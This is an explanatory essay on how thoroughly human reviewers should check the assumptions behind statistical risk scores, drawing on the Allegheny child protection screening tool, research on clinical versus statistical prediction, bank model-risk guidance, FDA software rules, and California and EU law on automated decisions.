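# How far human reviewers should check the assumptions behind an AI model's score

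## What a score contains and what a reviewer can check

A risk score is a number that a statistical model gives to a person's case, usually to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as a defendant missing a court date or a borrower defaulting. Courts, hospitals, lenders, employers and child protection agencies use such scores. In most of these settings, a person still makes the decision after seeing the score. Researchers disagree about how far that person should check the assumptions behind the score first.

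Child protection offers an unusually well documented example. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline screeners take reports of suspected neglect and recommend whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that turns county records into a score from 1 to 20. A screener might take a call from a school about a boy who keeps missing lessons. She handled an earlier report on the family and knows that the father, who once served a jail sentence, has moved out and that a grandmother has moved in. When she runs the tool, the screen shows "High Risk Protocol", which means that the county will investigate unless her supervisor overrides the default in writing. The model draws on more records than she has time to read, but she knows something about the household that those records may not include. Should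 she accept the notice or ask what produced it, and what could she find out if she asked?

### From county records to a recommendation

Every such model has a target, the recorded outcome that its developers train it to predict. For the second version of their model, described in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) chose court-ordered removal of a child from home within two years of the report. (The county has updated the model since, but this version has the fullest public description.) The choice assumes that removal is a good enough stand-in for serious harm. The developers acknowledge that nobody can measure true rates of maltreatment, so the model may in part predict how the child protection system responds to a family. Users can easily miss this difference because Allegheny County's web page, also titled *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes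 the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". A brief from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) correctly identifies the target as court-ordered removal. A screener who has read only the web page will misunderstand what the score estimates and can't discover the mistake from the score alone.

The training data came from reports made between April 2010 and July 2014. Each record paired one child with one report, and the developers used only the 45,801 of 82,211 records in which the county had investigated. The score therefore depends on the assumptions that families reported today resemble those reported then, and that patterns among investigated families also hold for families the county did not investigate. The screener's display shows none of this. By the second version, part of the first assumption no longer held, and the developers dropped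 public benefit records and most of the behavioural health fields because the data no longer matched what they had trained on.

The developers assembled 451 input variables for each child, and a regression method that discards weak predictors kept 126 of them. These include the child's age, the type of allegation, the number of reports in the past 90 or 365 days, whether Medicaid paid for the birth, and whether the alleged perpetrator has ever been in the county jail, however long ago. Screeners do object to inputs like the last one. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes one worker's view that a prison term from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The model also assumes that the records are correct. If a record is missing, the variable is set to zero, though for many kinds of variable a second one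 marks the gap. A screener can check the inputs better than any other part of the score, because she can open the family's files. She cannot see how much each input moved the score, because the display omits the weights, though the county provides them on request.

From the inputs the model computes an estimated probability of removal for each child, on the assumption that weights fitted to the earlier families also combine the facts correctly for this one. The screener never sees that probability. The developers rank the children and cut the ranking into twenty bands of 5 percent, and the score is the number of the band. A score of 20 therefore means the top twentieth, and has nothing to do with a 20 percent chance; in the test data, about 55 percent of reports in which a child scored 20 led to a removal within two years. As Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms,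 Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain, the screener sees only the highest score among the children in the household, and when the High Risk Protocol applies she sees no number at all. (Two of these three researchers also helped to build the tool.)

The threshold is the score at which the recommended action changes. In the second version, the protocol applies when a score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger. About 24 percent of reports meet that test, even though the top three bands hold only 15 percent of the children, because one high-scoring child is enough to flag a whole household. Whoever sets the threshold has to weigh an investigation's intrusion on a family and use of staff time against the risk that a missed case may end with an injured child. More data would inform that judgement, but someone would still have to decide how much each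 harm matters. A screener can easily learn the rule but will find it harder to discover how those harms were weighed.

The last step is the recommendation, which here is to investigate. It rests on the assumption that a high chance of removal is a good reason to investigate, which is different from claiming that an investigation will help. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) note that the risk score is only one consideration in this decision, along with recent investigations, available resources and the content of the call. The screener sees the recommendation more plainly than any earlier step, and it results from all of them.

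### What "20 percent" can mean for one person

Suppose the display did show a probability of 20 percent. *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, by Cen, Siderius and colleagues, lists five things that a weather app could mean by a 20 percent chance of rain. It might rain for a fifth of the day, or on 20 out of 100 days with the same conditions, or two forecasters in ten might expect rain. Rain might also be certain, but over only a fifth of the city or with a severity of 20 percent. The paper's second example is a job applicant to whom a hiring model gives a 20 percent chance of success. An employer would want to know whether the low figure reflects her abilities or the poor performance of the only other chemistry graduate the firm ever hired.

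Developers can test only the reading about 100 similar days, and they do it by checking whether the model is calibrated. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) gives the standard definition of calibration: for every score r, P(Y = 1 | s(X) = r) = r. This means that among the people who receive the score r, the share who go on to have the outcome is r. If a calibrated model scores a thousand families at 20 percent, about 200 of them will have a child removed.

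Forecasts can be calibrated and still be useless. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives the example of a place where it rains every other day and a forecaster says 50 percent every evening. Dawid also considers a second forecaster who has all the first one's information and more. Among the cases to which the first gives 40 percent, the second's forecasts will vary, but they will average 40 percent if both forecasters use their information properly.

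The hotline model can also be perfectly calibrated and still give poor estimates for individual families. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it scores 100 families at 20 percent, and that anyone who had visited the homes could divide them into 50 families with a 5 percent risk and 50 with a 35 percent risk. The model is calibrated because 20 of the 100 children can be expected to go into care, but a visitor would know that 20 percent is too high for half the families and too low for the other half.

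Each person belongs to many groups with different rates, so it is hard to say which group a model should use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) argues that data can show how often an outcome occurs in a large enough group, but not its probability for one individual. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) describes medical prediction methods that are each valid but give the same patient very different risks.

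Checking calibration separately for each race or sex is not enough either. Hu argues that for any model that makes mistakes, one can pick out the group of people on whom it makes them, and the scores are not calibrated in that group. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group. So calibration within one chosen group does not determine what a score means for a particular member, unless someone can say why that group is the relevant one.

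If a child scored at 20 percent is later removed from home, that does not show the score was wrong, because an accurate score means that about one in five such children will be removed. A reviewer can reasonably object to the score if she knows a fact that puts this family in a group with a different rate. But her own judgement also relies on a reference class, such as "families where the grandmother has moved in", and she may have only a rough idea of how often children in those families come to harm.

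### Two gaps in information

Hundreds of data elements may be attached to one report, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, and a screener deciding quickly cannot weigh them all. In Allegheny, she mostly lacks time and a method, because the tool uses only information that she could look up herself, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. In other settings, the reviewer may have no access to the records at all. Rittenhouse and colleagues also report that screeners do not learn what later happened to the families they sent on or turned away. A screener with ten years of experience may therefore have had almost no feedback, while the developers fitted the model to thousands of known outcomes.

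The reviewer also has information that the tool lacks. She has heard the caller's voice, and she may have dealt with the family. The first version of the tool did not use the allegation. The second has a variable for each broad type of allegation, so a report of neglect enters the calculation as a yes or a no, without the details. The score therefore includes some of what she heard, but the display does not show which parts.

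### Validating a system and reviewing a case

These gaps require two kinds of checking. System validation means testing a model's data, assumptions and accuracy across many cases, before and during the model's use. Case review means one person examining one score before acting on it.

Vaithianathan and colleagues linked county reports to records from the children's hospital in Pittsburgh to test whether the model predicts harm or only the system's response to families. A screener could not have run this test from her desk. Children with a high-risk report had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital visit for injury, and 1.46 times the odds for injuries classed as abusive. The researchers used cancer as a placebo, reasoning that a score that tracks abuse should not track cancer. Across all children, the link with cancer was weak and not statistically significant. Among non-Black children,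 however, the odds ratio was 1.68 and its confidence interval excluded 1, so the placebo test supports the score less clearly than the developers suggest in their summary. The hospital data are evidence that the score tracks harm, but it may also track how often families come into contact with institutions.

Validation can also find errors in earlier validation. The developers had overstated the accuracy of the first version because siblings could appear in both the training and test data. A reviewer could read many case files without noticing this. Statistical tests, however, would not have revealed that the father in the imagined case has moved out. Cen and colleagues propose that developers supply a specification with each system, stating its inputs, outputs, training data and objective. From this, a reviewer could at least learn what the validators had assumed.

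### Relying too much and relying too little

Over-reliance means following a system when one should not, and under-reliance means rejecting it when one should follow it. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, which means favouring an automated suggestion over other evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two forms. A screener makes an error of omission if she lets an alarming call go because a low score raised no flag. She makes an error of commission if she sends an investigator because the score was high, although the call had already explained the worrying record. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to stop using a system after seeing it err. Researchers have found it mostly in forecasts of what people will do, where even the best possible model will often be wrong.

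Many experiments judge whether someone should have followed a system's advice by whether the advice proved correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects that nobody can apply this standard at the time of the decision, and that it can give opposite verdicts on identical choices. For example, a system gives the same favourable recommendation for two loan applications with the same details, and the bank accepts both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, the bank relied properly on the system in the first case and over-relied on it in the second, though it had no means of telling the two applications apart.

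They prefer to judge by strategy, so following the system is right when it can be expected to do better than the person. In their example, the person is right 60 percent of the time and the system 99.999 percent of the time. An unsure person who follows the system will be misled about once in 100,000 cases. Judging by outcome would count that case as over-reliance, even though following the system was the correct strategy.

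Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show that grading by outcome can also lead researchers to misidentify the problem. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a system is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A reviewer rejects its advice three times, twice when it was right and once when it was wrong. She makes 89 correct decisions, one fewer than the system alone, which suggests that she should have followed it more. Yet nine of her eleven errors came from accepting bad advice, which looks like over-reliance when graded by outcome. Guo and colleagues therefore compare the reviewer with an ideally rational one who has the same information. They separate the loss from following the system too often or too seldom from the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

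The strategy standard fits the hotline better. Between 43 and 48 percent of the reports that met the high-risk test led to a removal (the developers' text and their table disagree on the figure). If removal is the test of a correct flag, a supervisor who accepted every flag would have been wrong more than half the time, even if investigating all those families was a sound policy. But the word "expect" is a weak point in the strategy standard. If the expectation rests only on past accuracy, the person should always defer to the more accurate party, and the two together can never do better than the more accurate one alone. To do better, she has to use the details of the case, as a photographer overrides the automatic exposure on a snowy day because she knows it is unreliable in snow. And if she misjudges how her own accuracy compares with the system's, the result can be worse than leaving the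 system alone. This difficulty is easy to miss when the gap in accuracy is as wide as 60 against 99.999 percent, but few decisions about people involve a gap that wide.

The main disagreement is about which details of a case a reviewer should examine, and there are four broad views. The first is that experts should test the assumptions once, for the system as a whole, and reviewers should then follow its scores, because departing from them will make decisions worse on average. The second is that when a person's liberty, family or livelihood is at stake, the decision-maker owes it to that person to examine the reasons behind the score in their case, however accurate the system is overall. The third is that a reviewer should leave the model's calculation alone and ask only whether she knows something relevant that it left out. The fourth is that reviewers have limited time for careful review,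 so an agency should reserve it for the cases where it is most likely to improve the decision.

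## First view: validate the system, then follow its scores

Most of the evidence for the first view comes from psychology, where researchers compared expert judgement with simple formulas long before courts and agencies had computer models.

### Meehl's comparison and the broken leg

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book on how best to make predictions from facts about a person. In what Meehl called the clinical method, an expert weighs the facts in her head, while in the statistical method a formula combines them the same way every time. He found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts.

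In one of these studies, a formula predicted the improvement of psychiatric patients who received shock therapy much better than the psychiatric staff did. This was even though staff also judged the improvement afterwards, at a meeting, which probably made their predictions look better than they were. The formula's inputs were rather vague impressions of the patients, of the kind psychiatrists form every day. So the staff could observe patients well enough to supply a useful formula, but they were worse than the formula at combining their observations.

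Many psychologists of the time thought that group figures had no bearing on an individual. Meehl quotes Gordon Allport, who denied that if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, this delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of doing so. Meehl answered that someone has to decide about this delinquent, and that a person who goes with the odds each time will make fewer mistakes over a career. In a 1989 article with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, he argued that anyone who thinks odds mean nothing for a unique event should not care whether the gun holds one bullet or five when forced to play one round of Russian roulette.

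Meehl did allow for exceptions, and broken-leg cases are named after his example. A formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in its data. But anyone sensible would disregard the formula that evening, even without data on cinema visits by people with broken legs, because they know that injuries that stop people from moving about also stop them from going to the cinema.

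In a 1957 article, Meehl advised overruling a formula when the case is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom. The 1989 article gives the reason. In several studies, clinicians who saw the formula's conclusion and were free to change it made too many exceptions, and they spoiled more correct conclusions than they fixed wrong ones. Meehl and his co-authors thought that more cautious clinicians might do better than the formula alone, but they admitted that nobody had tested this properly. The early evidence therefore counts against free overriding but leaves open whether rare overriding helps.

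### What 136 studies found

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, published by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, is the largest test of Meehl's claim. This meta-analysis pooled the results of 136 studies in which experts and a formula or other fixed procedure both predicted people's health or behaviour. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and the experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent.

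Experienced judges did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones. Experts also did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included a clinical interview, which counts against the belief that meeting the person gives a reviewer an advantage. But the two methods came out about equal in a large share of the studies. In those settings a formula may still be cheaper or more consistent, but a reviewer who prefers her own judgement isn't obviously making worse predictions.

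Meehl put the experts' share of wins even lower, at no more than 5 percent of the 136 studies, in a 1996 preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He and Grove suspected that some of these wins were chance results and that in others the clinicians had more information than the formula. If they were right about the second group, even the research most favourable to formulas leaves room for a reviewer who has extra information. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, nevertheless found that his original conclusion had held up well.

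Medical diagnosis is a partial exception. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that these rules, which doctors use to decide whether a patient has a particular disease, were rarely superior to doctors' own judgement. Usually one method missed fewer cases and the other raised fewer false alarms. The review covered only a limited number of studies, and detecting a disease that a patient already has is a different task from forecasting what someone will do next year. Still, the finding means that an agency has to compare its model with its staff on its own cases, rather than assume the model is better because formulas have usually beaten experts.

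### Why a consistent rule does well

Robyn Dawes showed in the 1970s that a simple formula can beat an expert. He used linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past data. Dawes also tried cruder weights, including equal ones, and reported his findings in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979).

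In one of Dawes's examples, an admissions committee at the University of Oregon rated applicants to a graduate programme, and the faculty later rated the same people as students. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An equally weighted sum of test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of the undergraduate college had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty's ratings. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee because only the applicants it admitted could be rated later, which makes any useful selection method look weaker than it is. But Dawes found the same pattern in other data without this problem.

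He also described formulas that researchers had fitted to experts' judgements instead of to the true outcomes. One group of psychologists had used a personality test to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Their judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnosis, and formulas that imitated them reached 0.31. The gain is small, but the formulas were based only on the psychologists' judgements. They did better because they gave each fact the same weight for every patient, whereas a person gives the same fact more weight on some days than on others. Researchers call this unwanted variation noise.

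A short calculation shows why a reviewer who adjusts a score can put the noise back. Let S be the score, expressed as a probability, and let Y be the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let e be the amount by which the reviewer raises or lowers the score. The average squared error of her revised forecast is:

E[(Y − S − e)²] = E[(Y − S)²] + E[e²] − 2E[e(Y − S)]

The first term on the right is the error the model would have made alone. The second grows with the size of her changes and always adds error. Only the third can reduce the error, when she tends to raise scores that were too low and lower scores that were too high. If the model already makes the best possible use of its inputs, S equals the true rate among people with those inputs. The third term is then zero for any change she bases on the inputs alone, so weighing them again can only add error.

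Private information, meaning anything predictive that she knows and the model does not use, can make the third term count in her favour, but she can still overcorrect. Suppose she raises a group of scores by 10 percentage points. This reduces the squared error only if the true rate in that group is more than 5 points above the original scores. If the true rate is only 3 points above them, raising the scores by 10 makes the forecasts worse, even though she was right that they were too low.

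No model uses its inputs perfectly, and the worker who objected to counting a ten-year-old prison term may have found a weakness in the Allegheny tool. On the first view, though, she should report it to the developers instead of correcting for it family by family. They can test on thousands of old cases whether adding the date of a prison term improves the predictions. If she adjusted the scores herself, she would have to guess how much to take off each one, and her colleagues would guess differently.

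### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Most of this research compared experts with formulas in studies that did not affect anyone's job. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined what happened when managers at 15 real firms received test-based recommendations and were free to ignore them. The firms were hiring for low-skilled service jobs that many people leave quickly. Applicants took an online test, and managers saw a green, yellow or red rating for each. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired someone over an available applicant with a better rating.

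The researchers judged hires by how long they stayed in the job. The firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. A draft of *Discretion in Hiring* estimates that introducing the test made hires stay about 15 percent longer. That figure does not measure the effect of overruling the test. The researchers also found that managers who overruled the test more often ended up with workers who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from.

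A manager might sensibly hire someone likely to leave sooner if that person would do better work. The researchers checked this using output per hour, which they had for some of the firms, and concluded that such a trade was unlikely to explain their result. They think managers made some exceptions because they had information the test didn't capture and others because they were biased or mistaken, and that the harm from the second kind outweighed the benefit from the first.

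The study compares managers with one another, so it does not show that each exception was a mistake. Managers were not randomly assigned to make many exceptions or few, and those who made many may have differed in ways the data did not capture. The study's relevance to the child protection hotline is also uncertain, because staying in a job is a much simpler outcome than a child's safety. The difference in feedback, however, favours the first view. Hiring managers can see within months whether a new worker has stayed, yet they still overruled the test badly on average. Hotline screeners have less chance to improve because they get almost no such feedback.

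### How banks validate a model

If reviewers are to follow a model, someone else has to check it thoroughly. American bank supervisors have explained how to do this in unusual detail. For fifteen years their main text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known to bankers as SR 11-7. In it, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, divided validation into three kinds of work.

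The first is to evaluate conceptual soundness, or whether the design makes sense. Validators read the developers' documentation, question the key assumptions and the choice of variables, and check that the data resemble the bank's own customers. They also change the inputs slightly, because a large jump in the output suggests an unstable model. The second is ongoing monitoring, in which staff check that the input data are still accurate, compare the model with alternatives, and look for changes in customers or markets. The third is outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened, including in a period whose data the developers did not use to build the model.

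The guidance asks for "effective challenge", the agencies' term for critical analysis by informed people who can get the model changed. These people need technical skill, enough authority to make the developers respond, and no stake in the model's approval. The agencies did not think a model's users could do this alone. Users can contribute knowledge of the business, but they tend to question the results that hurt them and accept the ones that help them. For instance, a loan officer whose bonus depends on lending volume has a reason to look hard for errors in low credit scores but not in high ones.

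In April 2026 the agencies, now joined by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced this text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new version keeps the three kinds of work and the idea of effective challenge, but it is looser. It drops the instruction to review each model at least once a year and lets the timing depend on the model and its importance. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. It excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), but still covers other AI models, such as those that produce credit scores.

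These texts show that an institution can check a model's assumptions far more thoroughly than any reviewer with a single file can. They are weaker evidence that institutions do so. The texts exist mainly to protect banks from losses, and a bank has a strong interest in knowing whether its model underestimates defaults. It loses much less when the model turns away people who would have repaid, and those people have no part in the validation.

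### Changed conditions and unusual people

The main objection to the first view is that validators can test a model only on cases that have already happened. Conditions may change after the test, and some people are unlike anyone in the data. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter from its 2007 manual for examiners of credit card lending, gives an example of the first problem. Developers may build a model during years of growth, when most borrowers can pay all their bills. In a recession, people may pay the loans secured on their homes or cars first and let their credit card bills go unpaid, which makes an applicant with the same record as before a worse risk for the card company.

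Supporters of validation reply that monitoring catches such changes and that a reviewer would not. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) describes a model that predicts 60 good accounts for every bad one at a score of 200, but the bank later finds only 30. The share of bad accounts at that score has roughly doubled, although the model may still rank applicants in the right order. A loan officer looking at one application could not detect this, but a report on all the loans would show it. The bank could then raise the minimum score for everyone, which is quicker than building a new model and more consistent than leaving each officer to guess how much the risk has risen.

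The reply is sound but limited, because monitoring is slow. According to the OCC, it can take 18 to 24 months to learn whether new borrowers are creditworthy, and a replacement model may need another 12 to 24 months. Banks can get an earlier warning by comparing the scores of new applicants with those of the people in the original data. This shows whether different kinds of people are applying, but not whether the same kind of people have begun to behave differently, as in the recession example. The Allegheny model has a two-year target, so the wait for its outcomes is at least as long as the wait for the banks' outcomes.

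The first view has more trouble with unusual people, because no report on thousands of cases will show that one professor has a broken leg. Its supporters handle such cases with a short list of permitted reasons for an override, a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. The OCC's 1997 guidance, for example, separated overrides based on a bank's own policy from those based on information the model lacks or rarely receives, such as a large deposit at the bank, and from those based on "gut feeling". The OCC wanted banks to set a maximum override rate, record the reason for every override, track how the resulting loans performed, and phase out any kind of override that had not proved effective.

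It also defined the rates exactly. If 1,000 applicants score above the threshold and the bank refuses 40 of them, the "high-side" rate is 4 percent. The "low-side" rate is the share of applicants below the threshold whom the bank accepts. Some banks had sent everyone with a score between 190 and 210 to an analyst and left those decisions out of the count. The OCC objected because decisions about borderline applicants are part of the evidence of how well the model works.

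Supervisors had two further reasons for caution about overrides. One was discrimination, since staff who can make exceptions may make them more readily for white applicants than for Black applicants with similar scores. The other was that overrides can seriously compromise later tests of a model, as the FDIC warned. If a bank hand-picks a few low-scoring applicants and they repay, it has learned little about the low-scoring applicants it refused.

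Overrides can also reveal faults in a model. The Federal Reserve and OCC advised in 2011 that if overrides are frequent, or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. That way, what reviewers notice in single cases reaches the people who can test it on many. However, the 2026 guidance has no passage on overrides, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, withdrew the 1997 document. A bank can still follow the old advice, but these supervisors have not replaced it with anything equally specific.

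The more tightly an agency restricts overrides, the longer it needs to find out whether the permitted ones help. The guidance does not discuss this drawback. Suppose a bank accepts only 20 low-scoring applicants in a year and would expect two of them to default if the overrides made no difference. If one or three default, the bank still can't tell whether its staff chose well.

The wording of the list matters too. In the imagined hotline case, the county could allow an override when the alleged perpetrator has left the household and someone has confirmed it. The screener could then ask her supervisor to depart from the default because the father has moved out, but not because the grandmother has moved in, unless the county had listed that too. A broader entry, such as "a significant change in the household", would cover both facts, but it would also allow overrides for many changes whose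 effect on the child nobody knows, leading to the excess of "broken-leg" exceptions that Meehl warned about.

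## Second view: examine the reasons in every case, as several laws require

A list of permitted overrides settles in advance which facts about a family can change a decision, and the family has no part in writing it. Supporters of the second view think the decision-maker owes the family more than this. When someone could lose a child, their liberty, a treatment or a job, they say, the decision-maker must find out why the system made its recommendation and be satisfied that those reasons hold in this case. In their view, this duty remains even if the system is accurate, just as a judge with an excellent record still has to give reasons for each sentence.

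### What the affected person is owed

Suppose the county investigates the family in the imagined hotline case, and the father asks why. If the county tells him that the school reported missed lessons and that he once served a jail sentence, he can reply that he has moved out, but he has nothing to reply to if it says only that the household met the high-risk test. In some settings, American law has long protected a person's interest in learning the reasons for a decision and answering them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must hear welfare recipients before it stops their payments, and that the official who decides should state the reasons and the evidence.

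The father wants to know whether the facts that raised the score justify investigating his family. A printout of those facts would not be enough, because it would only show why the score was high. The developers could produce such a printout for every household in the county, but only someone who has looked at this household can say whether an old jail sentence still matters.

Requiring one official to examine the reasons and adopt them as her own also gives the family someone who must defend the decision. Without this requirement, the screener can say she followed the protocol, the developers can say their tool only informs staff, and the county can say a supervisor was free to override it. All three statements may be true even though nobody has judged whether this family needed an investigation.

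Finally, people can't contest an error in a score if nobody can inspect how the score was produced. Houston's school district rated teachers by their pupils' test results, using a formula that a private company kept secret, and relied on the ratings when it dismissed staff. Bad data or faulty code could have produced a wrong rating, and a teacher had no way to find out. In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial, and the district later settled.

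Validation may not catch mistakes of this kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a county's files attach someone else's jail record to 100 of 10,000 fathers. The model's measured accuracy would hardly change, so validators might never notice. But each of those 100 fathers could spot the mistake at once if someone showed him the record.

Supporters of the first view have a strong reply. A screener who overrules a low score and sends an investigator to a family that didn't need one wrongs that family, and having good reasons doesn't make up for it. If case review makes decisions less accurate on average, it harms more people in order to give everyone an explanation. Many people would probably prefer a lower risk of error to an explanation.

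An agency might also meet much of the demand with less work by reviewing a case only when someone asks. An appeal can supply reasons, a responsible official and a chance to correct the record. But it comes too late for a defendant who has spent the weekend in jail, and job applicants often never learn that a score ruled them out. On the hotline, the worst error is a low score for a child in danger, and nobody is likely to appeal it. So the case for examining every recommendation is strongest where the harm is quick or hidden, or falls on someone who can't complain. It is weaker for a credit card refusal, where the applicant gets a letter and can apply elsewhere.

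### Medical software in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has described in detail what a reviewer needs to see. In 2016 Congress decided that software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it passes four tests. The fourth requires the developer to intend the software to let a health professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance dated 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these tests. The guidance does not bind developers, who may satisfy the law in other ways.

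The FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for and which clinicians and patients it suits. They should list the inputs, how to obtain them and the data quality required. They should also describe in plain language how they built the algorithm, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies, so that a clinician can judge whether the patients in those data resemble her own. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag inputs that are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

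The FDA gives the example of software that suggests follow-up for people with a chronic lung disease, based on their age and how far they walk each day. The display compares the patient's step count with those of similar patients and warns the clinician if several days of data are missing. The clinician can therefore see what the suggestion is based on and where it might be weak. Screeners using the Allegheny display get almost none of this information.

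The FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. This is easy when a program matches a patient's test results to the criteria in a published guideline, but much harder when a model combines more than a hundred weighted variables. The agency warns against overloading clinicians with detail, but it leaves developers to decide how much to include and suggests that some may need to test their software with users.

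Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth test because, in the FDA's view, a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The agency adds that automation bias gets worse when people must act fast. An alarm for stroke or sepsis therefore remains a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a slide presentation to industry (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), gives an example in which only the time frame differs. The FDA does not intend to apply its device rules to a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test, but the rules apply if the same program predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

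A product that fails the test is not banned but comes under the FDA's oversight, which can include a review before sale. For this kind of software, American law therefore treats case review and outside validation as alternatives, and the FDA steps in only if the clinician can't check the advice. This is a sensible division, but it depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible. If a busy doctor has all the recommended information on her screen but reads none of it, the software is still exempt.

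The FDA has relaxed its position on software like that in the heart example. The third test requires software to support a professional's judgement without directing it, and software that gives one specific answer fails. The FDA now says it will not enforce its device rules against such software if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. Protection against a wrong score then depends more on the clinician's own review.

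### California's three conditions

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) has written a much shorter definition of human review. Its rules cover businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as those about loans, housing and jobs. These businesses must give notice before using the technology, let people opt out, and give them access to information about its use. The duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output "without human involvement".

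Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to "interpret and use" the output, "review and analyze" it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The agency's board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025, according to CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) states that businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for automated decisions.

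In *FSOR Appendix B*, the CPPA answers public comments on how thorough a review must be. Some commenters asked it to replace "relevant" information with "necessary" information, arguing that nobody could examine everything that might be relevant. The agency kept "relevant" but said that a reviewer need not analyse "all" information. Other commenters wanted the rule to require enough time and resources, and a full description of the technology's logic. The agency replied that the duty to analyse the output already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources", but it did not say how much time is enough.

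The CPPA's first draft of the definition also covered technology whose output was "a key factor" in a human's decision. The rules would have covered a loan officer who gave a credit score great weight, even if she reviewed each case properly. Under the final version, they don't cover her if she meets the three conditions. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records that businesses also no longer have to identify their policies and training for these systems when they assess the risks, and they no longer have to evaluate whether a human should be involved.

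In California, a business can also refuse opt-outs in some cases if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can change the decision. According to myctrl.tools' copy of *7221(b)(1)(A)*, that reviewer "must consider the information provided by the consumer". The definition of ordinary human involvement has no such requirement, so an applicant may have a better chance to correct the record after being turned down than before.

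### The European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". Exceptions include cases where a contract requires the decision or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can usually demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

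The meaning of "solely" automated is therefore important. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, summarised its own and the European guidance. Reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They must weigh it up and interpret it, and they need the "authority and competence" to go against it. The European guidelines also state that a reviewer should consider "all the relevant data", which, as written, is a more demanding standard than California's.

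Courts have looked at whether the human review was real. Uber cut off several drivers after its software flagged them for possible fraud, and said its staff had checked the cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to the same article of the law.

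The EU's Court of Justice has twice ruled on credit scores. In the first case, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a bank had refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency supplied a poor score. She asked the agency how it had reached the score, and it refused to disclose the weights because they were a trade secret. The agency also argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

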